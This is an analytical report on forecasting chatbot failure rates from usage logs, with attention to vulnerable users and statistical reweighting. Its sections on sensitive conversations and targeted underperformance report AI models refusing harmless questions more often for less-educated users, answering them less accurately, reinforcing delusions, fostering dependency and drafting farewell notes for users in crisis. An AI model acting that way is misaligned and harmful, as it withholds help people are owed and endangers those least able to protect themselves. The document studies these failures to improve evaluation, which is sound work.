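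The bias formula applies here too, with the new uses as the uncovered share. If the new uses make up 5% of traffic, and the model fails 200 times per 100,000 in them and 20 times per 100,000 in familiar uses, the true failure rate is 29 per 100,000. A forecast that is exactly right for familiar uses would still be only 20 per 100,000.

The GPT-5 study covered four versions of one chat product over about seven months, so it was not a hard test of how well past conversations predict a new model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a large jump in what a model can do. The outcome data also covered only days 7 to 21 after GPT-5.4's release. People may take months to discover what a new model is good for, and a check in the first three weeks would miss most of the resulting change in how they use it.

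Use can shift quickly in coding as well. In tests based on OpenAI employees' Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra reasoned more about oversight than GPT-5.6, whose system card came out two months earlier. OpenAI attributes the increase to a shift in the conversations used in the tests. Employees of an AI company probably change how they use coding agents faster than most people do, but other customers may later make the same changes.

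### How far back to sample

Failure rates also change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments with the changes from one model to the next. In the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between consecutive ones, but in the categories with the largest changes, the release of a new model made more difference.

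Changes in customers' prompts are only one possible reason for the weekly variation. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during those weeks, so a rate could change even if customers kept asking the same things.

Chance must account for some of it too. GPT-5's roughly 200,000 conversations were spread over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A failure that occurs 5 times per 100,000 responses would turn up less than once a week on average in a sample that size, so its measured rate would jump between zero and 7 or more per 100,000 even if the traffic didn't change. For a failure as common as fabricated facts, chance would move the weekly rate by less than a fifth in most weeks.

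The team drew its GPT-5.2 prefixes from the whole period between December 11 and January 31 because a long window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal effects. It later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. The middle of the window it used was about ten weeks before the middle of the period in March that the forecast was meant to predict. If changing prompts steadily raised a failure rate by 3% a week, the rate would rise by 36% over those ten weeks. Prefixes from the last week of February would have been about three weeks old on average, and the rise would have been only 10%.

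A shorter window need not mean a smaller sample. ChatGPT has so much traffic that OpenAI could presumably draw 200,000 conversations from a single week. The reasons to use a long window are therefore variety and coverage of different seasons, which can matter. The GPT-5.2 window included Christmas and New Year, when students presumably ask for less help with homework than they do in March. A more recent sample would also have matched the season of release better in this case, but a developer that releases a model in September and samples only from August would have a recent sample that matches the season poorly. It could also replay some prefixes from the previous September, if it still has them. If the two samples gave very different rates, the developer would know before release that its forecast depended on the time of year.

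## Whether the log represents vulnerable users

A misbehaviour rate counts every failure equally, though the same failure can harm some users much more than others. A strict diet plan may not harm most people who ask for one, but it could set back someone recovering from anorexia. A vulnerable user is someone whom a given model response is more likely to harm, or to harm more severely, than it would the average user.

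On this definition, vulnerability depends on the response as well as the person. Someone recovering from anorexia is no more vulnerable than anyone else to a wrong answer about train times. A healthy graduate who has just moved abroad may be vulnerable to a false claim about visa rules because they have no way to tell that it is false. A developer therefore has to work out, for each kind of harm, who would suffer most and whether they appear in the log, since no single list of vulnerable people covers every harm.

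A log can give the right misbehaviour rate and still leave out much of the harm. In an invented example, 1% of responses go to people for whom a failure does 50 times the usual damage, and the model fails in 10 of every 100,000 responses for every group. Leaving those people out of the log would not change the measured rate, but they would suffer about a third of the harm, since (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

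### Missing, too few or unrecognisable

Vulnerable people may be missing from the log, too few in it to measure, or impossible to identify from their prompts. A larger sample helps only when they are too few.

When a 15-year-old uses her father's account, her conversations enter the log as an adult's, or not at all if he has opted out of sharing data. OpenAI sets stricter limits for teenagers on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, but the model can apply them only when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". The girl may therefore get weight-loss advice that the policy allows for adults. If the conversation is logged, a grader using the adult standard would count the harmful response as a success.

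A man in a manic episode may be just as hard to spot. He writes that he has quit his job and wants a business plan and a loan application by morning. His message is cheerful, fluent and specific, and any founder could have written it. The warning signs may be in the forty messages he has sent since two o'clock, or in another conversation last week. A prefix keeps the earlier messages from the same conversation but not the other conversation. OpenAI has a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from several conversations. A replay of separate, de-identified conversations would lack signals from the other conversations unless the developer restored them. It could therefore miss the danger and understate the protection the man would get from the live product.

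There is some evidence that users who show only implicit signs of delusion get worse answers. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study of simulated conversations with deluded users, found that models confirmed delusions and enabled harm more often, and intervened less, when the signs were implicit. In 51 of 128 scenarios, they offered no safety intervention. If the grader is a similar language model, it may miss the same signs, and the failure would then go uncounted.

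Someone writing in a second language is more likely to be present in the log but too rare to measure. A Bengali-speaking care worker in Leeds who asks about a medicine in English counts as an English user. If people like her receive 0.1% of responses, a sample of 700,000 contains 700 responses to them. Even if the model failed in 300 of every 100,000 such responses, the sample would contain only about two failures on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. Sampling more of these responses would help if the developer could identify them.

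The log probably includes some people with poor mental health. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a survey of American adults, found that 24% used language models for their mental health and that these people had poorer mental health than the other respondents. But a survey of use can't show whether a developer's filters remove their conversations.

### How many users show signs of crisis

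OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates for October 2025. The last column below uses the message shares to calculate the expected number of messages in a sample of 200,000, about the size of the sample used for the GPT-5.4 forecast.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected in 200,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
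| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 20 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 100 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 60 |

In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Some people appear in more than one row.

If these shares still hold for the more than one billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), at least 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But a random sample of 200,000 messages would contain only about 20 with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to measure how the model treats different kinds of people who show these signs.

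OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change estimates this low. It accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. For example, a detector might find 90% of the messages showing mania or psychosis and wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the others. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, it would flag about nine messages correctly and ten wrongly out of every 100,000. False positives push the estimate up, while missing the man with the business plan pushes it down, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

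The measured share of mental health conversations depends even more on the definition than on the detector. An analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, reported by the medical news service epocrates, put the share at 0.21% when it counted only those in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem. That is 21 times the share of messages OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania, and about a hundredth of the 24% in the survey of American adults. The three figures don't contradict one another, because they count different things (conversations, messages and people) and define mental health use differently. A developer must choose one of these definitions before it can tell whether its log has enough mental health conversations.

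### The forecasts for sensitive conversations

In the forecasting study, Williams and colleagues tracked three categories closely related to these signs: emotional reliance (encouraging harmful dependency or exclusivity, or manipulating the user), mental health (reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs) and self-harm (unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide). The rates below are per 100,000 responses, and the counts are estimates calculated from the rates and sample sizes.

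| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Failures behind the forecast | Failures behind the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 21 | 225 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 6 | 36 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 11 | 26 |

The first two rows do not show that the old log had too few vulnerable people. For mental health, chance is enough to explain the gap between forecast and outcome. The forecast was based on six failures, a count that could easily have been three or ten, and the outcome was only about 1.2 standard errors away. The self-harm gap is about as small in standard errors, and it is in the opposite direction, with fewer failures than forecast.

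The forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of 3. That gap is nearly five standard errors, so chance cannot explain it, but people missing from both logs cannot have contributed to it. Older prefixes caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so the replay environment must account for at least a little of the gap.

The remaining factor could reflect a change in customers. If people attached to another chatbot moved to GPT-5.4 that spring, the GPT-5.2 log would have missed them, which would be real undercoverage of future use. The factor could equally come from GPT-5.2's earlier replies in the prefixes, because attachment builds over many exchanges. If GPT-5.4 is warmer from the start, its real conversations may have become more intimate than the replayed ones ever did, even with the same people. Comparing how often each model's users showed signs of attachment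 in their first message, before either model had replied, would help separate these explanations.

Dividing the failure rates by OpenAI's estimates of how many messages show signs of crisis does not give a reliable failure rate for those messages. The result is 52% for mental health (5.2 failures for every 10 messages with signs of psychosis or mania), 7% for self-harm, and an impossible 107% for emotional reliance. The estimates come from different months and different graders, and the model can encourage dependency in someone who has shown no sign of it. Still, a rate of 5 per 100,000 sounds reassuring mainly because nearly all of the 100,000 responses went to people who were in no danger of having a delusion reinforced. Developers should also report the failure rate among sensitive conversations, using one definition for both counts.

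### Tests built from hard cases

Developers test sensitive conversations separately, but these tests do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added emotional reliance and mental health to the challenging prompts, with the usual warning that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the failure rate on the mental health test fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a drop of 90%. On the emotional reliance test it fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%. OpenAI estimated that the same update reduced undesired responses in real traffic by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance. By that estimate, 35% of the mental health failures remained in traffic, compared with 10% on the test, so someone who relied on the test would have expected less than a third as many failures as remained.

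The under-18 tests for GPT-6 Astra have the same limit. They cover six categories and use some of OpenAI's most challenging production examples, including adversarial ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, but OpenAI cautions against reading the results as estimates of how often the models fail in typical use.

OpenAI also ran these tests with its under-18 protections in place, so they measure what happens once the system has recognised a user as a teenager. If the system recognised 70% of teenagers, and the model failed in 2% of hard cases involving those teenagers and 20% of those involving the rest, the overall failure rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, but the test would show 2%. To estimate the risk to teenagers, a developer also needs to know how many teenagers its system fails to recognise.

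Some harm to teenagers builds up slowly and is hard to see in any single response. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, criticised chatbots for an empathetic tone that can feel helpful while delaying real intervention, and for follow-up questions that keep the conversation going. A grader might pass each reply even if the whole conversation kept a teenager from talking to an adult.

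### Transluce's simulated users

When a log contains few conversations with people in crisis, an evaluator can simulate as many as it can afford. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent evaluation of this kind in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations, totalling over a million messages, between simulated users and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

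Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many as difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored the simulated users' conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. People labelled some of the conversations to check the judges' scores.

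The evaluation also drew on real traffic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the work, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real ones, and has released a data set describing them.

Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and more often helped users connect with human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

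Most of the remaining problems arose when the user presented the situation as a task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story might be about the user. In the few remaining cases where models gave practical help with preparing for death, that help included writing farewell notes to relatives. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress in such requests. Responses also increasingly mixed helpful and harmful behaviour, so a model might urge someone to seek support and then write the note. These requests would probably be logged as creative writing or letter drafting, so a developer that looked for vulnerable users by topic would miss them.

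A model that "almost never" fails could still fail many times. If Transluce divided its conversations evenly, each variant had about 650. A model with no failures in 650 conversations could still have a true failure rate of nearly 0.5%. If 1.5 million people a week each had one conversation like the simulated ones, that would mean up to about 7,000 failures a week.

Transluce chose its 157 simulated users partly for their difficulty, so the 2% to 36% range does not estimate what happens to real people. The traffic patterns made the users' writing more realistic, but they could not reveal people who never use ChatGPT or Claude, or whose distress the companies' scans did not recognise. Simulation therefore works well for users who are rare in the log, but much less well for those missing from it. It helps with users whose distress is hard to recognise to the extent that someone thinks of writing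 them, as Transluce did with its task requests.

Most outside evaluators test models through the API, while most people use an app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that point users to help. It could test GPT-4o and other older models only through the API, so its results may not match how those models behaved for the public with the apps' scaffolding and safeguards.

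*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an earlier audit, found large differences between the API and the chat interface and concluded that testing through the API was not enough. Both findings can be true, since an app can behave very differently from the API without being safer overall. Like Transluce, the audit found that newer models do better, with ChatGPT-5 reinforcing delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface. It also found that conversations with almost the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn, which replaying a single response cannot capture.

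Chatbots are still weak at referring users to human help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in October that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often unable to direct users to resources. This is consistent with Transluce's finding that newer models improved, if the older models had started from a low level.

### When the same question gets a worse answer

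Models can serve some users worse than others even when those users are not in crisis. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added a short biography of the user before factual questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

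Those models are now obsolete, and few people introduce themselves with a biography. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use by changing how patients' messages were written while keeping the clinical facts. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic wording. Suggestions that the patient manage the problem at home rose by 7% to 9% across four models. The study is not a strict replication, and its models are also older than today's, but it suggests that a model can respond to how someone writes even when they say nothing about their background.

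A safety evaluation based on traffic could miss this problem even with perfect coverage. None of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 forecast is for honest mistakes or refusals of harmless questions. A model that refused to explain a medicine to the care worker in Leeds would score as well as one that explained it correctly. To detect the problem, a developer could take fluent prompts from its log, rewrite them with the errors of a second-language writer, and compare the answers. Any consistent difference would come from the writing, because the request stays the same.

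### The average or the worst-served group

Even with separate failure rates for vulnerable users, a developer would still have to decide how heavily to weight those rates. The invented figures below compare three models, assuming vulnerable users receive 1% of responses. In the harm score, a failure counts 50 times as much if it reaches a vulnerable user.

| Model | Failures per 100,000, other users | Failures per 100,000, vulnerable users | Average | Harm score |
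|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 1.4 | 21.0 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15.0 | 22.4 |

B has the lowest average, C is best for its worst-served group, and A does the least harm.

The average has practical advantages. It predicts how many failures the developer will have to deal with, and using it doesn't require agreement on who counts as vulnerable. It is also much easier to measure. If a developer divides a million responses equally among 100 groups, and the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 in every group, each group will have one failure on average. There is an 85% chance that at least one group will have four or more, so the worst-served group will probably appear to have at least four times the true rate just by chance.

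An average across all users allows a small convenience for many people to outweigh a grave injury to a few, who may be the least able to protect themselves. Judging a model by its worst-served group prevents this. It also protects against changes in the mix of users. The average failure rate can never exceed the worst-served group's rate, so if that rate is acceptable, the average will remain acceptable whoever uses the model, as long as each group's rate stays the same.

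Model C shows the problem with looking only at the worst-served group. It is slightly better for 1% of use but seven and a half times worse for everyone else. A developer could get a similar result by refusing every sensitive question, which would treat users equally only because none of them would be helped.

Weighting failures by harm seems the better approach. The choice often doesn't depend on the exact weight, so the developer may not need to know whether 50 is right. A does less harm than both alternatives at any weight between about 5 and 257, so the developer only needs to decide whether the true weight lies in that range. It can publish the separate rates for people who disagree. OpenAI already departs from equal treatment by setting stricter rules for teenagers, on the grounds that some risks may have "outsized or more severe impacts" on them.

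### Does finding vulnerable users require profiling them?

To count vulnerable users, a developer might have to infer from private messages that someone is 15, manic or barely literate. These labels could embarrass or endanger people if they leaked, and many would be wrong because the traits are so rare. Users might respond to the labeling by moving sensitive conversations to temporary chats, which would keep those conversations out of the log and make the undercoverage worse.

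Companies already make such inferences, but that is a weak defence of making more. OpenAI predicts whether users are under 18 and combines safety signals across conversations, but someone who accepts an age check for their own protection has not agreed to appear in a study of teenagers.

A better reply is that much of the work can be done without keeping a profile of anyone. A developer can label a conversation, add it to a total and discard the label. Transluce used patterns from real chats in its evaluation without receiving the chats, and a developer can rewrite prompts in less fluent English without knowing who wrote them. Software still has to read the conversations to find the patterns, so the developer should tell users that this happens. The developer should also withhold totals for groups so small that someone could be identified.

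These methods cannot produce an estimate such as 0.07% of weekly users, which requires the developer to link each person's messages for at least a week. Without that link, one person who sends 50 alarming messages looks like 50 people. Recognising a slow change in someone's mood may require linking messages for longer. The objection is therefore strongest against following individuals over time, and a developer that needs to do so could ask for volunteers. That would reintroduce self-selection. For example, a person in a manic episode who feels better than ever has little reason to join a study of people who are unwell.

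## What reweighting can and cannot correct

A developer that knows its log underrepresents some users can give those users' conversations more weight when it calculates a failure rate. Survey researchers have several ways of choosing such weights, but all of them use logged conversations to stand in for missing ones, so the correction is accurate only to the extent that the two are similar.

### Poststratification

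Poststratification divides the target population into strata, estimates the failure rate in each from the log, and averages these rates according to the strata's real sizes. If stratum j makes up a share Pⱼ of the target and has a logged failure rate rⱼ, the estimate is

Σ Pⱼrⱼ

In an invented example, group A accounts for 80% of a model's use and group B for 20%. The log holds all of A's conversations but only half of B's, because many people in B turned off data sharing. In the logged conversations, the model fails 2 times per 100,000 responses with A and 20 times per 100,000 with B.

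Of every 100 responses, 80 come from A and 20 from B, but the log includes only 10 of the responses from B. Logged responses fail at a rate of 2 per 100,000 for A and 20 per 100,000 for B, so the raw failure rate is (80 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 90 = 4.0 per 100,000. Poststratification weights B at its real share of 20% and gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per 100,000.

The weighted rate is correct if the model fails as often in the unlogged half of B's conversations as in the logged half. If it fails 40 times per 100,000 in the unlogged half, the true rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 per 100,000. The raw rate is then 3.6 too low and the weighted rate 2.0 too low, so weighting removes 44% of the error.

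Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If the unlogged half of B mostly asked for recipes and the model failed only 2 times per 100,000 there, the true overall rate would be 3.8. The raw estimate of 4.0 would be nearly right, and the weighted one would be almost 50% too high. In this example, weighting helps only if the unlogged rate is above 12, and the developer cannot read the unlogged conversations to find out whether it is.

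### Other ways to choose the weights

Poststratification needs the size of every stratum. A developer may know only separate totals, for example that half of all use is in languages other than English and that 40% comes from people under 25. Raking adjusts the weights to match one total, then the other, and repeats until the weights match both.

| Group | Share of log | After matching language | After matching age |
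|---|---|---|---|
| English, 25 and over | 50% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| English, under 25 | 20% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| Other languages, 25 and over | 20% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| Other languages, under 25 | 10% | 16.7% | 21.5% |

Matching age raises the share of other languages to 50.5%, so raking repeats the adjustments. Young people writing in other languages soon settle at about 21% of the total. The age and language totals alone would allow any figure from 0% to 40%. Raking gives 21% because it preserves the relationship between age and language found in the log. That relationship may be wrong if young people writing in other languages are especially likely to opt out.

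A different approach weights each response by one divided by its probability of entering the log. If yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of inclusion, the estimate is

Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

In the two-group example, π is 1 for A and ½ for B, which again gives 5.6. An evaluator that draws a random sample sets these probabilities itself, but someone has to estimate them when users decide whether to share their data. A developer could do so from account records, which list country, plan and sign-up date even for users who opted out.

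Density-ratio weighting, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* credits to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000), works on the prompts themselves. A prompt with features x gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_log(x)

where each p is how common such prompts are in that population. A kind of prompt that makes up 6% of the target and 2% of the log gets a weight of 3.

Researchers can't directly list how often each free-text prompt occurs, so they usually train a classifier to tell target prompts from logged ones. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) sets each item's weight at P/(1 − P), where P is the classifier's probability that the item comes from the target. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, a P of 0.75 gives a weight of 3. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), which develops methods for comparing language models,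 notes that this step requires only a sample of the target's inputs, not judgements of the responses. But the developer may not use prompts from people who opted out, so it can't include them in that sample.

### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier because a few responses can dominate it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

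n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the two-group example, A's responses have weight 1 and B's have weight 2. For every 90 logged responses, the formula gives (80 × 1 + 10 × 2)² / (80 × 1² + 10 × 2²) = 10,000 / 120 ≈ 83, or about 93% of the logged number.

Kish's formula overstates the effective sample size for rare failures because it assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group. The variance of a rare failure is roughly proportional to its rate, and B's rate is ten times A's. B's responses also carry the larger weight. With both accounted for, the weighted sample's effective size is only about 65% of its actual size.

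The extra noise from weighting can outweigh the benefit. If the true rate is 5.6 per 100,000 and the developer grades 100,000 responses, the raw estimate has a typical total error of 2.6 per 100,000 and the weighted estimate 2.9. With a million responses, the errors fall to 1.7 and 0.9. The two estimates are equally accurate at about 180,000 responses, close to the size of the samples OpenAI used for its forecasts.

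Density ratios can vary much more. If 1% of responses had a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 0.5, a sample of 200,000 would have an effective size of about 7,800 by Kish's formula. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that density-ratio weights can be unstable in finite samples, and describes raising them to a power to moderate them. An exponent of ½ would turn a weight of 50 into about 7. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves more of the original bias.

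### Multilevel regression and the Xbox study

Finer strata make it more plausible that logged and unlogged conversations within a stratum are alike, but they also leave fewer responses in each. Multilevel regression with poststratification was designed for this problem. It first fits a model such as

logit Pr(failure) = α + a_language + a_topic + a_country

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and each a is an adjustment for one language, topic or country. The model assumes that the adjustments of each type come from a normal distribution around zero, which pulls the estimates for sparse groups towards what similar groups would suggest. The second step averages the predicted rates using the real size of every combination.

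Reweighting's best-known success is an election forecast. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people polled on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, although he lost the election.

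Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left an average of about two respondents per cell. Their adjusted estimate on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote. The average error across the 51 state-level races, including the District of Columbia, was 2.5 points.

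A developer would struggle to repeat this. Party and past vote predict the next vote very well, and everyone in the Xbox sample had reported both. Wang and colleagues also had a good substitute for a census of voters, a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 people. They used the 2008 poll instead of the 2012 one so that the method could in principle have worked during the campaign. The contest was also close to 50–50, so every respondent with a preference provided useful information, whereas tens of thousands of graded responses may contain only one failure.

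Pulling sparse groups' results towards the average is risky if the aim is to protect the worst-served users. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) gives the formula for a standard version of this method. A group's own result gets the weight σ²/(σ² + d), where σ² is the variance between groups that the model cannot explain and d is the sampling variance of the group's result. The prediction from the other groups gets the remaining weight.

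A small language group with 20 failures in 50,000 graded responses has a failure rate of 40 per 100,000, and the sampling variance on that scale is 80. If σ², the variance of true group rates around the model's predictions, is 25 and the model predicts a rate of 10, the group's own result gets a weight of 0.24 and the published estimate is about 17. If the real rate is 40, the smoothed estimate understates it by more than half.

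Smoothing still helps on average. Kawano and colleagues tested it on a benchmark and on human-graded AI agent traffic, where they knew every outcome, and it beat estimates that used each group's data alone. But they drew random samples, so their result concerns noise in small groups and provides little evidence about people missing from a log. A developer that smooths its estimates should publish the unsmoothed counts beside them.

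### Typical gains

Weighting usually achieves much less than it did in the Xbox study. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, Pew Research Center, 2018) tested several weighting methods on more than 30,000 interviews with people who had volunteered for online surveys. It compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government and other surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking and tablet ownership.

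| Adjustment | Average bias, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 |
| Best method tested | 6.0 |

The best method removed only about 30% of the bias. Increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 8,000 did not change the bias that remained after raking. More sophisticated statistical methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points.

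The choice of variables mattered more. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity helped cut the average bias on political engagement questions from 22.3 points to 10.6, but slightly worsened the estimates for personal finance. Google found a similar range when it compared its own survey product with Pew's results, with weighting reducing the errors by 10% and 24%.

These percentages do not transfer directly to failure rates, but the lesson about choosing weighting variables does. Whether a model fails probably depends much more on what someone asks, and how, than on their age or country. The developer can measure what people ask, and how, only in conversations it is allowed to read. For the others it has account records, which are closer to the demographic variables that reduced the error in Pew's volunteer samples from 8.4 points to 7.7.

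### Two conditions for weighting to work

*Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) draws on causal inference to examine when a self-selected sample can give unbiased estimates. The two conditions that matter most for a chat log are that every kind of use in the target population has some chance of entering the log, and that logged and unlogged conversations within a stratum fail at the same rate.

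OpenAI's filters violate the first condition. Conversations with attachments and Temporary Chats had no chance of entering the log used for the GPT-5.4 forecast. Reweighting cannot correct this because the log contains no such conversations to weight.

A developer could use broader strata so that each one contains some logged conversations. If it groups all health questions together, for example, the weights are easy to calculate, but the estimate assumes that the model fails as often with a photograph of a rash as with a written question about hay fever. This kind of assumption becomes less plausible as the strata get broader.

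Density ratios can fail even when the effective sample size is high. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) used them to adapt the scores of AI judges from one kind of text to another. In a constructed test where the two kinds overlapped, weighting cut the prediction error from 0.324 to 0.256 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. On natural collections of text, a classifier could typically tell the two kinds apart perfectly, so there was no overlap. After the researchers capped extreme values, the weights were almost equal and changed nothing. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, so a developer who checked only that number would wrongly conclude that the weighting had worked.

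The same thing could happen to a developer comparing an old log with a new model's traffic. Most prefixes longer than one message contain replies from the model that was live at the time, and a classifier might learn to recognise each model's style. The old and new traffic would then look like two separate populations even if the customers had not changed. Using only each user's first message would avoid this, but it would ignore how conversations develop.

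The second condition fails when people's reasons for staying out of the log are related to what goes wrong in their conversations. For example, two women of the same age in the same city may both ask about medicines. One asks about antihistamines and leaves data sharing on, while the other asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous and has turned it off. Weighting by age, city and topic would count the first woman twice to make up for the missing second woman, even though their questions carry different risks.

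Selection by outcome is even worse. It occurs, for example, when a log includes opted-out users only if they rate a response. Kawano and colleagues simulated such selection with PRISM, a set of conversations in which users rated every response. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample, then estimated average satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adding an AI judge's predictions for all responses would not help, because the correction to those predictions would be estimated from the same biased sample.

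Kawano and colleagues also point out that nobody can verify assumptions about selection from the graded data alone. A log in which the second condition holds can look identical to one in which it fails.

### No census of future prompts

Even if both conditions hold, the developer needs to know the real size of each stratum. *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias* (Caughey et al., 2020) treats estimating these sizes as a separate task that comes before constructing weights. Pew's researchers had the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and used statistical modelling to add characteristics it doesn't record, such as party and religion. No equivalent exists for the prompts that customers will send to a model next spring.

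Reweighting is much easier when the evaluator has the whole population. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and discarded rewrites that did not preserve the original question. Because hard questions might be discarded more often, it sorted the originals into ten levels of difficulty and weighted the remaining rewrites to match the original mix of difficulty.

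An error in the stratum sizes causes an error in the estimate. In the two-group example, each percentage point of error in B's share changes the estimate by 0.18 per 100,000. If B's share were actually 30%, the poststratified rate would be 7.4 per 100,000 instead of 5.6.

A developer's own traffic counts are the best available substitute. They cover opted-out users and every product, and they count messages, which is the right unit for a rate per response. But they describe only current customers, and they lack topics for conversations the developer isn't allowed to read, unless software classifies those conversations and keeps only the totals.

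Population surveys of AI use include people who are not yet customers, so they can indicate who might become customers next. But they count people rather than responses. If a survey found that 20% of users were in group B, but each sent half as many messages as someone in group A, B would account for only 11% of responses. The failure rate across all responses would be 4.0, and weighting B to 20% would wrongly raise the estimate to 5.6. Survey data on topics is also hard to convert, because uses such as mental health support are defined differently in surveys and logs.

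Outside researchers could use OpenAI's published usage statistics to rake WildChat to the current mix of topics. That might improve on the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, who replayed an unweighted random sample of WildChat. But the statistics, like OpenAI's log, leave out people who opted out of training, so raking would not correct for their absence.

A developer can also avoid choosing a single target. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, depend on the mix of prompts, and introduced an interface where people choose their own weights for different kinds of prompt. A safety report could give the failure rate for each stratum so that a hospital or a school could apply its own mix. This would help when stratum sizes are unknown, but the published rates would still come only from logged conversations.

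### Reweighted evaluations of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly to measure people's opinions of their responses. In the largest example here, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They fitted a multilevel model and poststratified the results to census data.

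Age divided the participants most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. The mix of ages can therefore change a leaderboard considerably. Petrova and colleagues could not measure how much closer poststratification brought the results to the truth, because they had no true ranking to check against. Their participants were also paid members of an online panel. The method gave little information about safety, since 65% of comparisons ended in a tie when participants were asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety.

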